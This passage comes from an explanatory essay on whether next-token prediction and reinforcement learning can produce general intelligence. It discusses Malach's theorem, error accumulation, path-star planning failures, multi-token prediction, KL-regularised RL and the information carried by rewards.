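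4. Run the gates one after another. If there are T gates and each is wrong on at most a fraction ε/T of inputs, the whole chain is wrong on at most a fraction ε.

The theorem depends entirely on the training data. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no algorithm can efficiently learn all such functions from inputs and final answers alone. Intermediate tokens remove this difficulty, but in Malach's proof they come from a model that already simulates the target program. He concludes that if some computer program could achieve general intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from suitable data. This is correct, but producing the data as the proof does would require already having the generally intelligent program. Malach acknowledges that such data could be "costly, or even impossible" to obtain. *Position* (2025), which restates the theorem as part of a broader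 theory of deep learning, describes the condition slightly differently, as a need for training data on each of the simple functions that make up the complex one.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed for a task its *length complexity*, and calculates it for the parity of n bits. If each step combines up to k bits, the number of intermediate tokens is proportional to n/k, so larger steps make the text shorter. But the computation that gradient methods need to learn each step grows exponentially with k. If an expert skips several steps at once, a model may therefore learn almost nothing from a text that would have been learnable with those steps included.

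He also tested the idea by training a simple network, with 775 million parameters and no attention, to multiply two four-digit numbers. The training examples showed nearly every step of the method. The network got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and a reported 5.3% for GPT-4. The GPT models were general-purpose, lacked this special training, and are now old, so the comparison mainly shows how much the right data can help on a narrow task.

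Existing text contains many worked steps, in textbooks, forum answers and code, but no one knows whether it contains enough for general intelligence. Developers can add synthetic solutions, but if the model that writes them learned to do so through RL, prediction alone did not supply the ability. The theorem gives premise 3 strong support in principle, and support in practice wherever someone can produce the steps.

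### Pretraining at the scale of 2026

Some forecasters argue that pretraining at the scale available in 2026 is not enough for general intelligence. They say the leading models of late 2025 could not learn well enough from the text in their context to work around their own weaknesses. By contrast, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad even from a base model of moderate size. They infer that until the next large increase in computation, around 2029 to 2031, general ability would require a more general form of RL.

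This inference is reasonable but not secure. Those models had already gone through post-training, so their failings are only indirect evidence about pretraining. They are also now several releases old. The mathematics result does not show what a much larger base model could do with suitable data. Transformer points out that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

Sutskever, the best-known advocate of premises 1 and 2, doubts that scaling prediction is enough in practice. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the approach would go very far, but that this exact paradigm was quite likely not the final form of artificial general intelligence. More recently he described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" and said that the field had returned to an age of research, with bigger computers. Nobody has shown that prediction would be the most efficient route to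 general intelligence, and the first three premises do not imply that it would.

### Premise 4: drawing out the ability

A base model continues text, so the user must write a prompt whose likely continuation is the desired answer. This sometimes works very well. The New Atlantis reports that the base version of GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam, while the version trained with human feedback scored 77%, and that the two did about equally well on a broad set of tests. For these tests, at least, the ability was already present before the training with human feedback.

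In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that the second stage of training does not teach new knowledge but communicates how the network should behave. He also called that stage extremely important and named reliability as the biggest obstacle to making the networks useful. This supports a weak version of premise 4, in which prompting can often reveal an ability, but not the stronger claim that prompting makes the ability dependable. (RLVR is a different case, because its purpose is to raise success rates on hard tasks.)

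LeCun has argued that long answers are bound to fail. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If mistakes are independent and the model can't recover from them, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the probability of generating a sequence with no errors is about 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) similarly objects that current models cannot roll back an early error.

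Arbuzov and colleagues reply that tokens are not equally important. They divide an answer into k key tokens, on which its correctness depends, and n − k others that the context makes easy:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 9% of the tokens are key, each with an error rate e_key of 1%, and the others never fail, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 40% of the time. This is far better than 0.004%, but at 10,000 tokens, 900 would be key and the probability would fall to about 0.01%. To avoid exponential decay, k has to grow more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, since even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of decisions, but the 9% figure is a share of all tokens, so it doesn't support this. They describe their work as a synthesis and have not fitted the formula to a benchmark.

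A better reply is that the formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes a model never recovers from an error. A model cannot delete a token it has already produced, but it can write "that is wrong" and try again. Suppose a line of reasoning has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance of returning at each later step. As the number of steps grows, the probability that it is on track settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%.

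Sampling many answers also helps. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which taking the majority answer over several chains of thought raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. Voting works when attempts go wrong in different ways, but when a model lacks a fact, most of its attempts may contain the same mistake, which voting can't fix.

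Yet errors do accumulate on some tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models fail on tasks with many similar tokens because their attention is not precise enough to tell the tokens apart. Its formula for the error rate agreed with the observed rates in several cases, including some where the researchers had given the model an explicit algorithm. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests another cause. After one mistake in an answer, a model may make more because errors in its training data tend to be followed by more errors. The later mistakes would then be good predictions of how such text continues, even though the arithmetic is wrong.

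*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes errors that accumulate while a model generates text from a failure to learn the right probabilities in training. Accumulating errors can make a model fail even if it learned almost the right probabilities, so they don't show that next-token training fails to teach them. Next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, but that doesn't show that a model will learn the right one. LeCun's formula is therefore an objection only to premise 4. It also fails as a general law, since models can recover from errors. But a model has to learn to recover dependably, and current models have usually had RL as well as pretraining, so their success at long tasks can't establish that prediction alone would teach this skill. Premise 4 holds in practice for many short tasks but remains unproven for long ones.

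### Whether a predictor of human text is capped at human level

Another objection is that even if prediction works, a model trained on human text can at best match the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejects this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). As with the primes and their product, a text can be easy to produce and hard to predict. In one of his less artificial examples, the results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the researchers may have been unable to foresee. A writer may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. And people make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person will make.

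Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics on the forum where he published this said that the conclusion conflated two claims. The first is that human ability is not enough to minimise the loss, which is true, and which one reviewer said Yudkowsky settled on in the discussion. The second is that training will produce abilities above human level, which doesn't follow. Humans also can't compute unlimited digits of pi or play perfect chess, but the existence of such tasks is little evidence of how well a given system will do them. The argument therefore shows that the objective can reward abilities above human level, but doesn't estimate how far a real network will get.

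In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the players it imitates. They trained transformers of 50 million parameters to predict the moves in games from Lichess, an online chess site, leaving out players above a certain rating. The training data included neither the players' ratings nor the rules of chess. When sampled at a very low *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token almost every time, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

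Their theory explains why temperature matters. Assume several experts contribute equally to the data for every position. A perfect predictor then gives each move the average of the experts' probabilities, and sampling from it earns the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. Choosing the most probable move instead amounts to a majority vote. If three players each find the best move 60% of the time and scatter their mistakes among many other moves, sampling yields the best move 60% of the time, but the vote yields it every time. Experts who are strong in different kinds of position can also make up for one another's weaknesses.

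The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, and Zhang and colleagues link this to less diverse data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can outperform the players it imitates, but the gain comes from removing scattered human errors. It doesn't show that a model can find moves no player in the data would consider. The best models were also only about as strong as the lowest level of the Stockfish chess program that they played.

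When Patel asked whether next-token prediction could only match people, Sutskever proposed asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. The model might work this out from what it has learned about ordinary people. Patel wondered where the extra insight would come from. The training objective does not ensure that insight, because the loss rewards a model for predicting what people actually wrote. When an ordinary novelist writes dialogue for a genius, for example, the best prediction is dialogue that an ordinary novelist would write. The model may still extrapolate beyond what such writers could produce.

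The same problem arises whenever a model could give a better answer than the text it is continuing would. Suppose 70% of the people who answer some question online get it wrong in the same way. The best predictor gives that wrong answer a probability of 0.7, even if its internal representations contain everything needed to answer correctly. A low temperature makes the wrong answer even more likely, because it is the most common one. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself. To get the model's best answer, a user has to find a prompt that people would normally follow with the right answer, such as the opening of a careful textbook, or a developer has to train the model to give correct answers rather than likely ones.

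## Tasks on which next-token training learns the wrong solution

In training, a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own guesses. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. If the training text is "17 × 24 = 408", the model predicts the 0 after reading the correct 4, even if it guessed 3 for the first digit.

LeCun objects that errors accumulate as a model writes a long answer. A program that checks each step and goes back after a mistake could correct those errors, but it cannot help if the model never learned to predict accurately under teacher forcing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, describes a simple task on which teacher forcing fails in this way.

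### A star with one hard choice

The task, known as *path-star*, uses a graph shaped like a star. A start node sits in the centre, and several arms lead outwards from it, each a chain of nodes. The goal is the node at the end of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the start to the goal. Here is a star with two arms:

- 12 → 40 → 3 → 18
- 12 → 7 → 31 → 5

The prompt lists the six connections in random order, followed by the start (12) and the goal (18). The correct answer is 12, 40, 3, 18. Each graph has new random labels, so the model has to learn a general method.

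Only the choice between 40 and 7 is hard, and a simple way to make it is to work backwards from the goal. The node before 18 is 3, the node before 3 is 40, and 40 is next to the start.

Under teacher forcing, the model can predict the rest of the answer without doing this. When it has to predict 3, it has already read the correct 40, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 40 and copy the other end. It can predict 18 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first choice can still teach it to work backwards.

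That single token is a weak signal. Predicting 40 takes several lookups in a row, and an error in any of them leads to an arbitrary node, so a partly correct method does no better than guessing. With 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations to search, and the gradient would not indicate which were nearly right. Parity is hard to learn for the same reason. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) cites a construction by Hu and colleagues that turns parity into a version of this task.

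### Accuracies and controls

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer. The number of nodes in an arm includes the start node.

| Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
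| Ordinary next-token | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First choice only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Path reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| No teacher forcing | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the model was about as accurate as picking an arm at random, although it fitted its training data perfectly on all but the 20-arm graphs. A smaller transformer and Mamba, a recurrent network, did no better.

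To check for the cheat, the researchers gave trained models a random first node, which was often on the wrong arm. The models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, except on the 20-arm graphs. When the small transformer was given the correct first node, its accuracy barely fell even with arms of 40 nodes, so accumulating errors were not the problem.

The table's other rows show that the model still failed to learn the first choice when that was the only training target. So the cheat hurts learning by removing the training signal that the later nodes could have provided, and does not seem to interfere with the first choice directly. The model solved the task when it was trained to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, because each step then has only one possible continuation and copying is the right method.

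The last row shows *teacherless* training, in which dummy tokens replace the revealed part of the answer and the model must predict every node from the prompt. This makes the cheat impossible. The model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it was working backwards. But this objective is hard to train on. GPT-2 Large got nothing right on two of the shapes, and the networks trained from scratch almost always failed.

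A milder version of the problem may affect arithmetic. Teacherless training needed fewer examples of three-digit addition than ordinary training did, but ordinary training needed fewer still when the digits of the sum were reversed.

### Objective, order, data or architecture

The results with reversed paths suggest that token order causes the failure, while the teacherless results suggest that the training objective does. Later experiments make it harder to attribute the failure to either one alone.

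More data is not enough, because the cheat works on any number of graphs. A small dataset adds a separate problem. With 100 possible labels, the task with two arms of five nodes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ versions, so a model almost never trains on the same graph with two different goals and can learn coincidental patterns. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) added copies of each graph with different goals. This reduced overfitting, but ordinary language models still failed when the connections were in random order. They failed again in 2025, when Frydenlund used fewer labels and generated new graphs throughout training, for a total of 100 million examples.

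The amount of data does matter for other training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that two of them did worse when trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs than they had in earlier work, which used new graphs in every batch.

Architecture also affects whether a model learns the task. In an ordinary language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model needs different rules for linking two connections depending on which comes first in the list. Frydenlund proved that such a model can represent a solution, but training did not find it. An encoder-only model, in which information can flow both ways, learned the task. With extra layers and the added copies, it succeeded in at least 10 of 11 runs for every number of arms from two to five.

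The 2025 experiments are the strongest evidence against blaming the objective alone, because several of them kept ordinary next-token training and changed only the examples. In one, the prompt named a random node on the correct arm instead of the end node. The cheat still worked for every node after the first choice, yet the model learned to solve small graphs. When the named node is close to the start, the model needs only one or two lookups, and it can build longer chains from there. Mixing graphs with arms of different lengths also helped, and so did training on certain trees and testing on star graphs.

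Frydenlund concludes that the original task lacks easier versions from which a model could learn one step at a time. This explains the results well, but all of these methods got worse as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original.

In another experiment, the model first had to write down the two ends of every arm, which requires following chains but not choosing between them. It could name the node next to the start but usually failed to match it with the end of the same arm, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The hard part seems to be rebuilding a chain from a shuffled list, and may not involve planning at all.

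Models can learn the task even by next-token prediction if the graph is stored in their parameters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on one huge star. Some training examples gave single connections, in both directions, and others gave complete paths to some of the goals. The model then found the paths to goals whose complete paths it had never seen. It had arranged its internal representations so that the similarity of two nodes reflected how many steps apart they were, even if they had never appeared together in training. This turns a long chain of lookups into something more like heading towards a place on a map. The researchers cannot fully explain why this arrangement emerges.

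### Predicting several tokens at once

*Multi-token prediction* trains a model to predict the next k tokens at every position, usually with a separate output for each. The loss averages over the k outputs:

L = −(1/T) × Σₜ (1/k) × Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here T is the length of the sequence, m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability from the output that predicts m tokens ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, the model in the earlier example has to predict both 40 and 3 after reading only as far as 12, so it can't get 3 by copying from 40.

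Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small transformers this way but had them generate one token at a time. On stars with two arms of five nodes, training with k = 2 reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% with every amount of data tried.

They also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every step and copying doesn't help. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training was still better in most settings, so removing the cheat can't be multi-token training's only advantage.

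Their theory explains the extra benefit for the smallest case, a path of three nodes. The output that predicts two tokens ahead has an easy target, the goal, which is already in the prompt. Learning this target trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then only has to find the node that leads there. In ordinary training, the training signals for the two layers are mixed together, so neither layer learns its part.

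The gains on other problems varied a lot. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% with k = 7. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Multi-token prediction does not always solve the star task either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on stars with five arms of length five, even with four outputs. Only training the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. But Huang and colleagues found the same backward pattern of attention in a larger transformer on stars of about that size, so success seems to depend on details of the set-up.

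Some leading models are already trained with multi-token prediction rather than next-token prediction alone. Huang and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example.

### Tasks with many right answers

A related problem arises when a model has to invent something. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question that leads to it.

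The artificial version of the task uses a graph of parents and children. The model has to write two children of the same parent, then the parent. Under teacher forcing, it can easily work out the parent from the two children it has read, so it never learns to choose the parent first and has to learn which children can follow which. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, choosing the parent first means learning about 5,000 links between parents and children, while learning the pairs of children takes about 250,000 examples.

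The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and measured the share of its outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Combining the next-token and teacherless objectives raised this share nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks. Next-token models failed mostly by repeating training examples. The teacherless objective helped little or not at all in an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model. But a diffusion model of similar size, which fills in a whole sequence over several passes, did up to five times as well as the next-token model.

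In three of the tasks, no token order makes the problem easy, so reversing the text is not a general fix. However, Nagarajan and colleagues describe their result as data inefficiency, and expect the gap to shrink with more examples. The evidence from real text is weak, because when they fine-tuned models to summarise news, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every dataset.

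### Do large models plan ahead?

To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on tasks like this. It counted a case as planning only if a model represented the later word internally and that representation caused it to write the word. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. In rhyming verse, the models kept track of the rhyme and the end of the line, but even the large ones did not plan backwards from the rhyming word. The models did plan backwards when the researchers steered them towards particular words in prose, and this planning increased with scale.

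Other studies also find planning that is real but limited:

- *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that transformers prepare information for later tokens when an artificial task requires it. Small language models did little of this on ordinary text, and larger ones did more.
- *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models looked only a few tokens ahead on grammar tasks but much further on path-finding, with next-token as well as multi-token training.
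- *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) could predict future tokens from the internal states of Llama and Qwen models, but much less well as the distance grew.

A future word can be readable from a model's internal state without the model using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested readability and use separately in three model families. In all three, signs of a plan at the end of a line became easier to detect as the models grew, but whether changing the internal state changed what the model then wrote depended on the architecture and scale. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that a model may represent what it is about to write and still have a bad plan.

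These findings show that next-token training can produce some planning. They are weaker evidence that it produces good planning over long stretches of text, and some of the released models' ability may come from later training.

### What the failures prove about pure prediction

On the star task, a network can predict badly on new examples even though it is able to represent the right solution and has trained on plenty of correct examples. So the third premise of the argument for next-token prediction, that training can find a good model of the data, is false for some datasets.

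Despite these failures, every ability may still be learnable by next-token prediction on some corpus. Malach's theorem requires the intermediate steps to come before the answer, whereas in the star task they come after the hard choice. Models learned the task easily when Frydenlund had them write the path backwards before giving the answer. A model could do the same in a chain of thought if it has learned to.

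Nobody knows how much ordinary text has the structure that caused the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels do, because an author may plan the resolution before the conflict that leads to it, but they did not test this or try very large models. Frydenlund considers the suggestion unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because small changes to the star task make it learnable. Natural text also has meaning and varies in length and form, so it should contain some of the easier cases that the star task lacks.

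That is a good reason to doubt the claim about novels, but some valuable text puts the hardest choice first. A published proof may begin by defining a strange-looking function and then show, line by line, that it works. Next-token training on such proofs teaches a model to check the function but helps it much less with finding one. More proofs written the same way may not fix this. Either someone has to write down how they found the function, or the model has to search for one itself.

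## What reinforcement learning optimises, and the case for reward

A model that has to search for its own solutions needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and in RL the reward provides it. RL's update rule is close to that of next-token training, but the two objectives favour different models.

### The two gradients

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a text y after some prompt. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes with each of the network's parameters, so a small step along the gradient raises it. Next-token training raises the average log-probability of texts in the corpus. Its gradient is

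average of ∇ log p(y), over texts y from the corpus

RL raises the average reward of the model's own attempts, which is the sum of p(y) × R(y) over every possible attempt, where R(y) is the reward. Because ∇p(y) = p(y) × ∇ log p(y), the gradient of this sum is

average of R(y) × ∇ log p(y), over attempts y sampled from the model

This is called the *policy gradient*. It doesn't involve the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a non-differentiable source, such as a unit test or the result of a game.

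The two gradients point the same way in one important case. If a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, only the correct attempts contribute, and the policy gradient becomes

success rate × average of ∇ log p(y), over the model's correct attempts

If a developer saved the correct attempts and trained the model on them with next-token prediction, the first step would go in the same direction as the RL step. After that, the two methods would diverge unless the developer collected new attempts after every update.

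The RL gradient is scaled by the model's success rate. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, it is only a hundredth as large as the next-token gradient on the correct attempts. Plain RL therefore gives little weight to problems that the model nearly always fails, although many algorithms rescale the rewards to compensate.

If every attempt gets a reward of 1, the policy gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1 and can't all rise. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average gradient. Algorithms often subtract the average reward to reduce noise. If one of four attempts at 17 × 24 is correct, the correct attempt then gets a weight of 3/4 and the others get −1/4 each.

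The two objectives also have different optima. In the earlier example of a question that 70% of people get wrong, log loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, but average reward is highest when that probability is zero.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to the one that RL started from. It helps to preserve fluent text and makes it harder for the model to drift towards strange answers that get high rewards by mistake. If p₀ is the starting model, the objective is to maximise

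average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

KL(p, p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over attempts sampled from the new model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model favours texts that the old one considered unlikely. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can use this formula to rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*). The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*.

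Suppose the starting model answers correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer has a reward of 1, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148. The correct answer gets a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, and the wrong answers together get 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The new probability of a correct answer is

1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99) ≈ 60%

With β = 0.1 it would be over 99%, and with β = 1 it would be under 3%.

An answer with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models almost never give an answer exactly zero probability, but rare answers have nearly the same problem. With β = 0.2, an answer that starts at one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, and the model would initially need about a million attempts, on average, to produce it once. Removing the penalty changes the optimum but doesn't make that first success easier to find.

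The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with the same reward. If the starting model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, the optimal model does too. So RL with this penalty reweights what the starting model could already write, and that model acts as a prior. A real network can behave differently because an update on one problem also affects others, so pass@k experiments are needed to find out whether RL adds abilities.

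### Bits per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward tells the training algorithm at most one bit about each attempt. If the success rate is s, the average is

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

The average information from an attempt peaks at 1 bit, when the success rate s is 50%. At 1%, a success provides about 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only about 0.014 bits because it was expected. The average is about 0.08 bits. It is the same at a success rate of 99%, so eliminating a model's last few failures takes many attempts.

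In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers what this means for training costs. He compares how much a model could learn from each token it processes in pretraining with how much it could learn from each token it generates in RL.

| Training | Most information per token, in bits |
|---|---|
| Prediction, at the very start | 16 |
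| Prediction, once the model knows how common each token is | 11 |
| Prediction, for most of training | about 3 |
| RL on attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 |
| RL on attempts of 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 |

The figure of 10,000 tokens is based on DeepSeek-R1. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a May 2025 version used about 23,000. The figure of a million is Ord's guess at how much OpenAI's o3 wrote in tests on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. As tasks get longer, the model writes more tokens but still gets only one bit for each task. Ord quotes Steve Newman's remark that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

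These numbers are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that a model may learn much less. To check that pretraining comes close to the limit, he estimates that GPT-4 had about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives it roughly 3 bits of storage per token. But this result seems to be partly a coincidence, because the K2-Horizon flagship has only about 0.4 bits of parameter storage per pretraining token and so can't have stored 3 bits from each.

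Much of the information in text is also noise to the model. Finzi and colleagues' rough extrapolation implies about 0.09 bits of learnable structure per token for a trillion tokens of text. If we use that number instead of 3 bits, the advantage of pretraining over RL on 10,000-token attempts falls from about 30,000 times to about 900 times. That is still very large, and the 0.0001 bits per token for RL is only an upper limit.

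A bit from a reward may be more useful than a bit from text, however. Ord gives the example of a hastily written forum comment, whose exact wording contains many bits of information that help with almost nothing. A reward can indicate whether an attempt succeeded, which is nearly always relevant to the task. If a good answer is one of a hundred that the starting model is equally likely to give, identifying it takes about 6.6 bits, and a hundred attempts provide about 8. A small amount of information can therefore change behaviour a lot when the pretrained model already gives good answers some of the time. Collecting that information still takes a lot of computation, because a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each add up to a million tokens.

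Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt by giving credit for partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. The text a model reads during the attempt, such as error messages and search results, might be a richer source. In the usual form of RL, this text serves only as context for the next action. Training the model to predict it would use far more of the information, but would also reintroduce prediction as a training objective.

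### Depth and breadth

RL has succeeded at mathematics and programming despite Ord's low estimates of how much information it provides. He hypothesises that RL produces great depth in the areas developers choose to train, and that the lack of information limits breadth instead. DeepMind's early RL systems reached superhuman scores on Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up more of training.

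This is a guess about generalisation, and measuring information per token can't confirm or refute it. One bit could strengthen a generally useful habit, such as checking an answer before giving it. The Atari systems started without pretraining, so they may be a poor guide to a language model that can already relate one task to another. Greg Kamradt has praised how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar environments, which is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, though outsiders can't tell how much of that ability came from RL.

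They also can't tell how much computation the leading laboratories spend on each objective. Laboratories rarely publish the length of attempts, so Ord had to estimate it from scattered figures, and a public token count for pretraining covers only one side of the comparison. Even a full breakdown of computation wouldn't show which objective produced a model's abilities. According to Transformer, RLVR accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, while most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

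### Reward is enough

Some researchers think reward should be the main objective, or even the only one. David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues made the most ambitious version of this claim in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough". CoRecursive's *The Bitter Lesson* summarises the paper as claiming that all of intelligence comes down to a system maximising a reward.

The argument starts from the demands of a rich environment. A squirrel that is rewarded only for eating has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its food and keep other squirrels away from it. Nobody needs to reward perception, memory and social skill separately, because each of them leads to more food. The claim can be divided into three steps:

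1. In a sufficiently rich environment, getting a lot of reward requires many different abilities.
2. An agent that learns by trial and error can become good at getting reward in such an environment.
3. It will therefore acquire those abilities, without a separate objective for each.

This argument has the same form as Sutskever's argument for prediction, with reward in place of low log loss and the environment in place of the corpus. It also has a similar weakness, since the first step shows what a very successful agent would need, but most of the difficulty is in the second step. Squirrels also don't begin trial and error from nothing, because their brains evolved over a very long period.

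An agent that learns from reward has the advantage of not being limited to what people have written down. Silver and Sutton developed this point in a 2025 paper on what they call the era of experience, discussed in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver told *Wired* that human data are like a fossil fuel that offers a remarkable shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are more like a renewable source.

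Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion in April and has no product yet. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes the planned system as one that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin are announcing their own firm's investment, so their description is evidence of what the company plans but not of whether the plan is likely to work. The best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples, but board games have exact rules and a clear winner.

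### Sutton's objection to prediction

Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on RL, has a more basic objection to next-token prediction. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he used computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". By this definition, a system needs a goal in the world for its actions to be right or wrong. Sutton thinks a next-token predictor has no such goal, and therefore no ground truth about what it should say.

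In one sense this is wrong, because training compares every prediction with the token that came next. But that token only shows what somebody wrote, and the objective doesn't penalise the model for being wrong about the world. Sutton's objection therefore applies to training by prediction alone, but it is weaker against current models because RL gives them tasks at which they can succeed or fail.

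Sutton explained his position at greater length in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and the co-founder of his company, Oak Lab. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimated that the fluent use of language is only about 20 to 25% of intelligence. He didn't explain how to measure that. He also considers language models both a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson", the principle that methods which scale with computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Language models scaled extremely well at first, but he expects the finite supply of human text to limit their further progress.

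Sutton thinks synthetic data don't solve this problem, because the world is vastly more complex than any program people could write to imitate it. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate suitable training data, experts would first have to work out how such a drone should fly, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. The interviewers pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers repeatedly corrected those simulators after real-world tests, and that an agent should be able to correct its own simulator.

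Sutton also argues that no animal learns from examples of correct outputs. A child who hears the word "Paris" learns what to say, but nobody can tell the child how to move its tongue and vocal cords to say it. This argument is strong for robots, which rarely have recordings of the right motor commands, but weaker for language models, because they output text, and existing text contains many examples of what people wrote in similar situations.

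Sutton wants agents to learn a model of the world and plan with it, which requires them to predict the results of their actions. He objects that language models instead learn to predict people's behaviour, and that they stop learning once developers release them.

### Finding and defining the reward

One objection to the case for reward is that an untrained model may never receive any. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, such a model would write a particular three-token answer about once in 16 quadrillion attempts. Every attempt before the first success would get a reward of zero, so the policy gradient would be zero too. Training on next-token prediction first solves this by giving the model a reasonable chance of success before RL begins.

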